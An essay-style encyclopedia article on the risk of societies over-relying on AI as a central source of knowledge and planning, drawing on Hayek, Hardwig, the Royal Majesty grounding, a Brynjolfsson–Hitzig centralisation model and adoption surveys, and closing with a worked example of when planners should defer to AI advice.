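# Over-reliance on AI as a central source of collective knowledge and planning

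## What it means for a society to depend on AI for knowledge and planning

A whole society could come to over-rely on AI as a central source of knowledge and planning. Its people and institutions would take most of their questions to one AI system, or to a few similar ones, and let the same systems draw up plans whose results arrive decades later. They might then trust the answers more than their accuracy warrants, lose the ability to manage without AI, or both.

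Collective knowledge is what a society can find out and use through its people, records and institutions together. It has never been held in one place. Much of it is in libraries and databases, and much of the rest is unwritten know-how scattered among individuals, as the economist Friedrich Hayek stressed. An AI adviser that had absorbed most of the written part and could answer questions about it in seconds would be a large gain, especially for people who could never afford a panel of experts.

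People hoped for a central source of knowledge, and feared depending on one, before electronic computers existed. H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938), a collection of essays and lectures, proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a standing staff would keep revising and that anyone could consult. Wells wanted full copies in many countries so that no single disaster could destroy it. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and lectures. They have come to distrust first-hand observation, and nobody understands the whole Machine any longer. When its repair system begins to fail, they complain, then get used to the faults, and finally die when the Machine stops.

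### Reliance, over-reliance and dependence

Reliance means acting on a system's output without establishing the answer independently. A pilot flying in cloud, for example, relies on the artificial horizon to level the wings. That trust is justified because the instrument is very accurate and the instruments beside it would reveal a fault. Pilots also train to fly with it covered, so they can manage without it.

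Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy and the user's means of checking it justify. It can happen even to people who are fully able to manage without the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot was not programmed to handle the change and steered by that estimate. The ship ran aground about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

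The officers had radar, charts and Loran-C, a radio-navigation system based on land transmitters. The second officer knew Loran-C was accurate in those waters but did not check it. When he failed to see a buoy he expected, he told the captain he had seen it. He then did nothing when lookouts reported a flashing red light and, later, blue and white water ahead. Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

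People depend on a system when they can no longer perform a function acceptably without it. This can be true even when they trust the system as much as they should. No national weather service could produce its five-day forecast by hand, but forecasters compare the computer's output with the actual weather every day and know fairly precisely how much to trust it. Dependence can also continue after people stop relying on a system, in the sense of acting on its output. During an outage there is no output to act on, but the need for the system is most obvious.

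*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats over-reliance as something a person does on a particular occasion, and "overdependence" as a longer habit of substituting the machine's processes for one's own judgement and learning. Either can arise without the other. The paper also separates both from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a clerk in a hurry may act on an output he does not much trust.

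*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a common experimental definition of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the correct answers, but it works badly for a government deciding whether to build a dam, because nobody will know for decades whether the advice was right. The definition would also count a ministry that always follows an adviser who is right 99 times in 100 as over-relying once in every hundred decisions, however sensible its policy. For planning, it makes more sense to ask what the user could have known and checked at the time.

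Relying too little on AI is also a failure. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. A planner who has seen an AI system make one silly mistake may well ignore it the next ten times, even though it is right.

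### An invented case: the thirty-year plan

Suppose the government of a dry country of ten million people asks an AI system to draw up a thirty-year food and water plan. The plan sets how much groundwater farmers may pump, where to build two dams, which crops to subsidise and how much grain to keep in reserve. For years, the system's harvest forecasts have been more accurate than the government's own.

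This is long-term planning in the strict sense, which means choosing actions now for results decades or more away, when feedback comes too late to correct the first choices. If the plan overestimates the main aquifer's yearly refill by a fifth, the wells might not run noticeably low for fifteen years. By then the dams will have been built and the farmers will have planted orchards.

The ministry relies on the system from the first day. It over-relies if it adopts the system's figure for groundwater refill without drilling test wells or asking a hydrologist, because a good record on harvests is weak evidence about groundwater. It has become dependent if a drought comes ten years later and nobody in the country can recalculate the allocations without the system.

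A well-meaning AI system that is right nearly all the time could bring the country to this point, and the better its record, the less reason anyone has to check it. A good deal of writing on AI risk instead concerns systems that pursue their own aims against human interests. The two dangers can combine, since a hostile system could easily mislead a ministry that trusts it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reliance does harm even when the answers are accurate, because a finished answer lets the user skip evaluating it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, remarked that over-reliance "evolves silently", unlike a technical failure.

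### How a language model holds knowledge

The adviser in such a case would probably be built on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction errors. The model stores a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, as a tendency to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. This tendency is spread over many weights rather than kept as a separate record.

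The spread is uneven, which gives engineers something to work on. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the recall of such a fact depended disproportionately on a few modules in the model's middle layers. On one account each module works rather like a lookup table: a pattern standing for the subject (the key) goes in, and a pattern carrying the associated fact (the value) comes out. Let *W* be the module's grid of weights, *k* the key for "Eiffel Tower" and *v* the value that an editor wants the module to return. The simplest edit replaces *W* with

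$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying this by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the module now returns the new fact. Unlike a correction to one card in a library catalogue, this edit also shifts the output for any other key *k′*, by $(v - Wk)\,(k^{\top}k')/(k^{\top}k)$, which is zero only if the two keys have no overlap.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) says a good correction to a model should change only the targeted fact, alter few of the weights, hold however a user words the question, and leave the model's general quality intact. But *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a test of about 5,000 edits in which methods that rewrite weights updated connected facts less than half the time. Larger models handled connected facts better, so current systems may do better than this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work in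 which edits that succeeded on the test prompt did worse under natural questions or after a series of further edits.

The usual alternative is more training, but *Co-LMLM* (2026) notes that this often weakens some of the model's other abilities. The paper also notes that models recall a fact less well the more rarely it appears in their training text. This matters for local planning because a model that reliably recalls facts about the Eiffel Tower may not recall the refill rate of one aquifer in a small country.

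Developers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before the model answers. An official can open an entry in the collection, see its date and author, and replace it. *Co-LMLM* belongs to a line of research that goes further and moves facts out of the weights into an editable store during training. The weights still determine how the model combines the passages, what it leaves out, and what it says when the search finds nothing useful. So the ministry could replace a faulty aquifer survey in the collection within a minute and still have no sure way of telling whether the old figure, learned in training, was affecting the advice on crops.

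### Trust in many experts and trust in one system

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that almost nobody works things out for themselves, or could. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for instance, without having the evidence. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. Instead, he had good reason to think that somebody else had good reason to hold them.

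A reason of this sort is evidence about the expert and adds nothing to the case for the belief itself. Hardwig still thought it rational to believe on that basis. Otherwise, the more a culture found out, the less rational its members would become, since each would hold a smaller part of the evidence. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would also end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts, adopting their judgement in place of his own.

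Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper from 1983 on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups by region, measured 300,000 promising events and isolated 47 that counted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. They were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory in the ways the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

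If Hardwig is right, people already depended on others for knowledge before they had AI systems to trust, and "think for yourself" is as poor a general rule for dealing with AI as it is for dealing with a cardiologist. But relying on AI changes the safeguards around the trusted party. Hardwig's layman can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, suspend belief when he sees that experts are divided, and refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. Experts also test one another's arguments, so Hardwig thought that a biased researcher who might fool the public would be found out by his peers. The chain of trust also has to end in somebody who has the evidence.

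Most of these protections weaken when everyone relies on the same AI system. Asking it again does not provide a second opinion, and a rival system trained on much the same text is less independent than it seems. The ministry's reviewers, the opposition's advisers and the university's hydrologists may all be reading the same output in different words. Disagreement that would have given the ministry reason to wait can go unnoticed, even where the underlying studies conflict. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a search engine returns a set of documents for the reader to weigh, whereas a generative system returns one synthesised answer. A generative system can lay out the conflict, but only if a developer builds it to do so or a careful user asks.

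People also learn whom to trust by seeing results. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates the time left in a cycle. The error is harmless because the owner learns to allow for it. An AI that advises on everything from tax to groundwater is unlikely to have one constant error that people can allow for. And by the time the results of a thirty-year plan are known, most of the people who could have learned from them will have retired.

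Human experts also learn from the same textbooks, follow the same fashions, and have made the same mistakes. A patient in a remote town may have had one doctor and no second opinion, and an AI system gives that patient an independent one. Society starts to lose independent opinions when the system replaces other sources of advice, or when those sources begin to rely on it.

### A reliable answer and an understood one

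Someone can get a correct answer from a dependable source without knowing why it is correct. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, bases an account of AI on an old distinction in the theory of knowledge between reliabilist justification and reflective knowledge. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to have access to the reasons. A builder can use Pythagoras' theorem for a lifetime because it has worked before, but someone who has followed the proof can also see what it assumes, and so can tell that the theorem will fail over long distances on the Earth's curved surface.

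In Hila's view, a society needs some people in each field who understand the reasons for its conclusions, while everyone else keeps asking whether their sources deserve trust. Not everyone has to understand everything. Commuters rightly trust a bridge, and the engineers who designed it rely on equations they did not derive. Hila argues that language models pass on conclusions whose reasons people have already worked out. If specialists also start accepting answers without knowing the reasons, Hardwig's chain of trust no longer ends with someone who has the evidence.

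The claim that models only pass things on is the weakest part of the paper, since it concerns the systems of 2024 and may not hold for later ones. But the distinction does not depend on that claim. Even if the AI system could justify its aquifer figure perfectly, a minister who adopted the figure without following the justification would still have only a reliable answer. When the rains shifted, he could not tell which parts of the plan assumed the old rainfall. He could ask the system to explain, and Hila expects that people who use language models in this way may come to understand more than they did before. However, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, the mere presence of an explanation can win trust even when its content is random and unrelated to the output.

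Hila describes a trade-off in which people have less incentive to reason through a task as the model gets better at it. But Hila also raises the possibility that reasoning would become worthwhile again if the stock of knowledge that people had properly examined began to stagnate. That correction could be quick in programming, where bad code often fails the same day. In groundwater management, it would take about as long as water levels in wells take to fall.

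### Four tests of how central a source is

A central source is a system, or a few similar systems, that most people and institutions consult first, with few independent alternatives. One can judge how central a source is by the share of questions that go to it, the number of independent alternatives, how well users can check its answers, and how long it would take to replace. The entries below are rough judgements.

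| Source | Share of questions | Independent alternatives | Ability to check | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public library system | Small | Many: other libraries, archives, booksellers | High: readers can compare one book with another | Hours to use another library; decades to rebuild a rare collection |
| Wikipedia | Large for general facts, small for specialist decisions | Many, including the works it cites | High: citations and a dated record of edits | Days to put up a copy; years to rebuild the body of editors |
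| Satellite navigation | Most questions of position at sea and on the road | Several satellite systems, all using weak radio signals; few others | High for anyone who looks at landmarks, radar or a chart | Minutes for a trained crew; years for a new land-based network |
| An AI adviser on the thirty-year plan | Possibly most questions, on every subject | Few, and perhaps trained on much the same text | High for arithmetic, low for a forecast decades ahead | Days to switch to a similar system; many years to train hydrologists |

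One source answering a large share of a society's questions is fairly harmless by itself. Wikipedia answers a great many, but anyone may copy it, and readers who doubt an article can check its footnotes for sources that existed before the article did. How long it takes to replace a source depends on what replaces it. A ministry that could change AI suppliers in a week might believe it had a fallback, then find that the second system gave the same refill figure for the same reason.

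Satellite navigation is the closest analogue to an AI adviser, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had other instruments and ways to check their position. The NTSB attributed the grounding to their failure to use them, as well as to poor training and poorly designed bridge equipment. Alternatives that nobody uses also tend to disappear. The United States switched off its Loran-C transmitters in 2010, so a second officer in the same waters today would have one fewer instrument to consult.

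A navigation receiver answers only one kind of question, though, and a ship's crew can check its answer against the coastline. The AI adviser on the thirty-year plan would answer questions about water, crops, prices and population together. The ministry might also ask it which hydrologist to hire, which studies of the aquifer to believe, and whether the plan needed an outside review.

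## Why AI could become the main store of knowledge and the centre of planning

Nobody has to decide that an AI system should hold a country's knowledge and draw up its plans. Millions of ordinary choices could bring that about, as people look for a quicker answer and managers look for a cheaper way to run a business. The argument that they will has four premises:

1. AI systems can absorb what people have written down, and much of what people know but have never written down.
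2. Joining that knowledge in one place improves coordination.
3. Cheap, good answers draw people away from their other sources.
4. Competition penalises those who hold back.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if combining knowledge did not improve coordination, a society might have an excellent AI store of knowledge but no reason to let it plan anything.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

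The classic objection to central planning dates from 1945, after economists had argued for decades over whether a socialist government could run an economy efficiently. Ludwig von Mises said it could not, because without private owners to buy and sell factories and machines, these would have no real market prices. Planners then could not tell which use of a machine was worth most. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

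Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no planning board could have enough information. He conceded that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of pure logic. But separate people each hold only incomplete and often contradictory pieces of those facts, and nobody could give them all to a single mind.

Hayek was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week, rather than scientific knowledge, which he was willing to suppose a panel of experts could master. A shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty uses this kind of knowledge. It goes out of date quickly and tends to be lost when it is turned into statistics. A figure for a country's total stock of some material, for example, leaves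 out differences in location and quality, which may be what matters to the person who needs it. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot still has to fit his decisions in with everybody else's, and Hayek thought prices let him do so. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economise on tin, although hardly any of them know what happened and nobody has ordered them to.

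Planners kept hoping that computers would overcome the objection. *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide Soviet computer network for allocating resources in 1962. The CIA set up a special taskforce in response. The Soviet authorities balked at the price, more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and never built the network. Lange came to think that an electronic computer could solve a planner's equations in under a second. But Hayek also held that much of the knowledge never reaches the planner in a form that a machine could process, a problem that faster computers don't solve.

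### Whether AI can absorb unwritten knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI makes local knowledge portable in three ways. It turns archives and paper records into text that a distant manager can search. It picks up tacit know-how from the traces that skilled people leave, such as call transcripts, eye movements and the driving records of whole fleets of cars. It also finds patterns that nobody knew, for instance in protein structures or fraudulent payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that Walmart's analysts, with detailed sales data from every till, can now know this better than the shopkeeper. The slides the two presented in September 2025 list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.

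Machines can acquire some tacit knowledge, such as how to drive. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that "we can know more than we can tell", held that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. He was right about the theory, but engineers built self-driving cars by training them on data.

Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas markets are full of human intentions. It gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a local businessman is asking for more time to repay a loan. To train a system on such meetings, somebody must first decide what to record. They might include the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but leave out the handshake and the pauses. Making that choice already requires much of the judgement that the system was supposed to learn.

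This is a good objection to a system that learns from a fixed list of features, but it is weaker against one that learns from raw sound and video, or that deals with borrowers directly and collects data on which of them repay. The essay anticipates this reply and claims that only somebody who personally bears the risks can judge such a case properly, which is more an assertion than an argument. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay commented that predictions of the form "AI excels at X, but falters at Y" have often been wrong over the past decade.

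Rare cases look like a more durable obstacle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that systems trained on past data do well on common patterns but can fail in the vast number of situations with little or no data. Radiologists, for instance, keep an advantage on unusual diagnoses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink, and it may. Some knowledge will also stay out of reach because the people who have it don't want to share it. A farmer who knows how much water lies under his land, for example, has little reason to tell a ministry that is about to set his quota.

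### A model of headquarters and local managers

Even if knowledge can be moved, people will move it only if someone gains from doing so. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model who gains, and when, using a headquarters and two local managers. In their café example, they consider whether headquarters should own both cafés or each manager should own one.

The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then chooses how much effort to put into improving the business. A manager might spend his evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this kind of effort, so each party does only as much as is in its own interest. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties divide it.

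They divide it by the Shapley value, under which each party is paid the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. The two managers cannot do business together without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager joins before headquarters, he adds only what he can make alone. In a sixth of the orders he joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third he joins last. Ownership affects his share because a manager who owns no café can make nothing alone.

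Suppose that one more hour of a manager's effort adds \$100 when he works with headquarters and they have only his café between them. Let λ (lambda) be the gain from coordination: if headquarters controls both cafés, the same hour adds λ × \$100. Let α (alpha) be the share of the \$100 that he could realise alone in a café of his own. His reward when all three parties cooperate is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. The rest of his reward for the hour is

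- λ × \$100 ÷ 6 if headquarters owns both cafés;
- \$100 ÷ 6 + α × \$100 ÷ 2 if he owns his own.

Central ownership therefore gives him the stronger incentive when

$$\frac{\lambda}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination must make the manager's effort at least 60 per cent more productive. If he can achieve nothing alone, α is 0 and any λ above 1 is enough.

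Headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, whatever the managers do. All three parties invest too little to begin with, because each supplies all of its own effort but receives only part of the proceeds. So when λ exceeds 1 + 3α, central ownership leads all three to invest more, and the total surplus rises. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Below the threshold, the managers invest less under central ownership but headquarters still invests more, and the total surplus can still rise if headquarters' effort is valuable enough.

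Brynjolfsson and Hitzig bring in Hayek's argument by giving each manager a second asset, his local knowledge, without which his café produces nothing. If this knowledge cannot leave his head, headquarters can get no use out of his café while he is absent, even if it owns both cafés. The other manager's reward therefore no longer includes the coordination gain. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest whether or not it owns the cafés. The only remaining effect of central ownership is that the managers lose their fallback and so invest less. Local ownership is then better, however large λ is.

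With α at 0.2 and λ at 2, the manager's reward for the extra hour, apart from the part that never changes, is as follows:

| | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can move | \$33 | \$27 |
| Knowledge cannot move | \$17 | \$27 |

On this account, AI moves a business from the bottom row to the top row. Once headquarters can own the café manager's knowledge as well as the café, the case for leaving him in charge depends on how much he can do alone.

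Headquarters must also be able to cope with all the information. In a larger version of the model it has *N* managers and can process the affairs of only *K* of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership does better whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can keep track of 50 of them and about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because models can now take in hundreds of pages at once and look up the rest. They assume that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same λ however many cafés are involved, which they admit is a strong assumption.

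The idea applies naturally to groundwater, since every well on an aquifer affects its neighbours and coordination could bring very large gains. But the model compares only two patterns of ownership, so it doesn't show whether a ministry should set pumping limits, which it could do without owning any farms.

### Knowledge can also flow outwards

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, accepts that AI could centralise power but argues that it could equally decentralise it. He points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers many of the local decisions. AI could give the café owner those headquarters skills, so he could forecast demand and manage his own stock. In the model, this would raise α, and each increase of 0.1 in α raises the threshold for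 λ by 0.3.

Goldfarb adds that one person with AI may be able to do the work of a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also expects AI to spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did, and sees no particular reason why it should not. By late 2024, 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. Online marketplaces already combine central coordination with separate decisions by thousands of small sellers. Goldfarb does not think all of this would be welcome, since widely available AI could also help people plan cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

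Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had granted in passing that headquarters' knowledge might travel outwards, though they thought coordination would still favour the centre wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. They also list three countervailing forces of their own:

- People may stay better at some decisions, especially those that turn on rare cases or on reading a face.
- Even if machines made every decision, many separate machines might do so, because signals take time to travel and no contract among machines could cover every contingency.
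- Voters and customers may insist on human judges and pilots, or pass competition and privacy laws that stop firms from pooling data.

They expect the exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

Goldfarb seems to me, on the question of who decides, to have at least a draw. 

But his reply covers ownership and decisions, not where the knowledge comes from. A million restaurateurs might each own their business and make every decision themselves, yet put every question to the same AI system. Power over the restaurants would then be widely spread, but the knowledge used to run them would come from one place.

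### Knowledge that exists only once somebody acts

All these arguments treat knowledge mostly as something that already exists and could be moved. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English text of a 1968 lecture, describes competition as a way of finding out facts that would otherwise stay unknown. There would be no reason to hold a race if everyone already knew who would win. Through trading, for example, people find out which goods are scarce and how much others value them.

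In the dry country with the thirty-year plan, for example, some farmers in a bad drought would sell their water and let a field die, and others would pay almost anything to save an orchard. The ministry's AI system could survey them in advance, but most could not answer reliably because they have never had to choose. The prices at which they would trade become known when they trade.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model only partly addresses this difficulty. It allows for new knowledge, because a manager's effort can include learning new things about his neighbourhood. But it assumes that headquarters and the managers know from the start which business they are in, and that no rival enters with a different idea. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig come closest to the problem in their remark about turbulence.

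Goldfarb does better because his many small entrepreneurs would try many different things, provided they do not all ask the same adviser what to try.

In an essay on AI and central planning, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) read Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as its use. He doubted that even an all-powerful language model could deal with knowledge that never enters into statistics. He also argued that even if a model could, a planner might still use that knowledge for the wrong ends. Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible, in a famine that killed five million people.

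Discovery is central to the Cosmos Institute's argument. In 1979 Akio Morita launched the Sony Walkman despite objections from the rest of the company and surveys that had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. According to the essay, no amount of data would have revealed the demand, because the Walkman itself helped create it.

The example shows that surveys can miss something important, but it does not show that only a market could have found it. A headquarters can also experiment by selling a strange product in twenty shops, and an AI system could run many such trials at once. A central planner is more likely to lack somebody free to try what the planner thinks foolish. Morita could overrule his colleagues because he had co-founded the company, and if Sony had refused, a rival could have made the bet. The reader who distrusted predictions about where AI falters also seems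 right that the essay explains why we will not get a totally planned economy, but does not rule out one far more centralised than today's.

Evidence will not settle the matter soon. Hayek himself said that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because the observer does not know the facts either. One can only compare whole societies and see which do better. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's related argument that AI is especially unlikely to predict outcomes accurately in systems whose parts influence one another. An economy over thirty years is such a system. For example, farmers who read a plan for it will change what they plant.

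### How many people ask AI first

Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a guide for marketers, reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, citing an OpenAI disclosure of August 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries. Finding information was still one of the three leading uses in the second quarter, along with writing and practical guidance, according to OpenAI.

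Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* summarises a working paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers on about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Information-seeking made up 24 per cent of conversations, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. These figures cover consumer accounts and exclude the products OpenAI sells to businesses, so they cannot show how often company boards or government ministries consult AI, or whether they consult it before other sources.

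The best evidence on what people consult first is about news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. Among those who used chatbots for news, 24 per cent said one reason was that a chatbot is the first place they go for most things. That is roughly one in forty of all respondents, although it misses people who take their other questions to a chatbot first and never ask it about news. Press Gazette noted that the use of chatbots for news is not rising in Britain and the United States.

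So far, chatbots mostly add to people's other sources of news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18 per cent use them, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. Users most often ask follow-up questions, but a third ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable. The answers affect which other sources people trust, even if they go on reading newspapers.

In some cases, a chatbot may be the only source available. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Someone who asks about a child's fever at two in the morning isn't choosing a chatbot over a doctor, because the surgery is shut.

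People can use AI widely without depending on it. A billion people might use a chatbot every week and still go back to search engines and colleagues within a day of losing it. To measure dependence, researchers would have to take the system away and see how well people managed, which usage counts and surveys of habits don't test. The decline of some human-written knowledge sites is a more worrying sign, because those sites are among the sources people would go back to.

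### What competition does to those who hold back

Firms may have less choice than individuals. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock.

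Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures on concentration. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. They also cite research showing that firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger. This evidence fits the idea that centralising knowledge gives firms an advantage, but big chains also paid less for supplies and loans, and most of the change happened before language models existed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

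Competition can also reward firms for being different. If every other café uses the same AI system to write its menu, a café that writes its own may stand out. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement from an AI developer, argues that an organisation does best by developing its own knowledge and adapting a model to it. The company builds tools for adapting models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The statement cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back onto a highly automated production line so that people would keep the knowledge needed to teach the machines.

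Both kinds of pressure work somewhat differently on a government. A ministry that declines to use AI does not go bankrupt, but it may look slow beside its neighbours, and a minister who ignored a system with a good record would have to explain that decision after a bad harvest.

### One dominant system or several similar ones

Acemoglu found it easy to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. In 2023 he saw Google and Microsoft as leading the field. The evidence from 2026 fits several competing systems better than a single one. ChatGPT is the largest by several measures, but people also use Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and firms such as Thinking Machines are still entering the market. Still, most of the AI in use comes from "a handful of places", as Thinking Machines points out.

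Goldfarb expects competition among a handful of developers to limit any one developer's power, and a user whose system fails can turn to another. Competition offers less protection against mistakes, since rival systems trained on much the same text may make the same ones.

Thinking Machines' remedy is to let each organisation train a model on its own knowledge. A ministry could gain a good deal from this if it has its own well records. Without them, it would be adapting the same model as everybody else, with no new groundwater data to train it on.

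## When planners should defer to AI advice

A ministry with a capable AI adviser has to decide what to do when the adviser and its own staff disagree. Suppose the staff answer 70 in every 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the AI system answers 90 correctly. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the staff do no worse on the questions that the system gets wrong. On average, 100 questions then divide like this:

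| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff right | 63 | 7 |
| Staff wrong | 27 | 3 |

The ministry gets 90 of 100 answers right if it always follows the system and 70 if it always follows its staff. If it tosses a coin over each of the 34 disagreements, it gets 80 on average. This loses half the gain from following the system, though it may feel prudent. If each question is whether a village's well will last the summer, a ministry that always follows its staff misjudges 20 more villages in every 100 than one that always follows the system.

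Overruling the system makes sense only when the staff can tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about. Suppose that in ten of the 34 they know something the system does not, such as the opening of a new pumping station, and that they are right in six of those ten. The ministry would raise its total from 90 to 92 by overruling the system only in those ten cases. If it did so whenever the staff felt confident, its total could easily fall below 90 again.

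### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Some philosophers think that when a person recognises a more reliable authority, the authority's judgement should replace, or "preempt", the person's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view for human experts. The rival "total evidence" view treats the authority's judgement as a strong reason to weigh alongside one's own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether people should let the judgements of AI systems that outperform them preempt their own reasons.

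For the ministry, the two views usually recommend the same answer but justify different degrees of confidence in it. When the staff and the system agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95 per cent. When they disagree, the system is right in 27 cases out of 34, or 79 per cent. An official who weighs both still sides with the system in an ordinary disagreement, but knows that the disagreement is a reason to drill a test well. An official who has let the system's judgement replace the staff's has the same 90 per cent confidence in every case. The staff's judgement adds this information only if they form it without the system's help.

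Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is an AI. Any authority may overlook something its user knows, but users may assume an AI system has already taken their reasons into account, because its record is good and they cannot see how it reached its answer. People can also learn to trust a bad authority. They may catch a human expert hesitating or contradicting himself, whereas an AI system can influence what its users read while showing no sign of doubt. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of a bare verdict also has no other basis for her decision if the verdict is wrong.

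The worry about unexplained verdicts applies to a diagnostic system that returns only a label. It applies less to a language model that gives its reasons and states how confident it is, as long as those reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference if

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
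- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has reasons of their own that the system probably did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than its name suggests, since a user who finds none of the four conditions simply defers.

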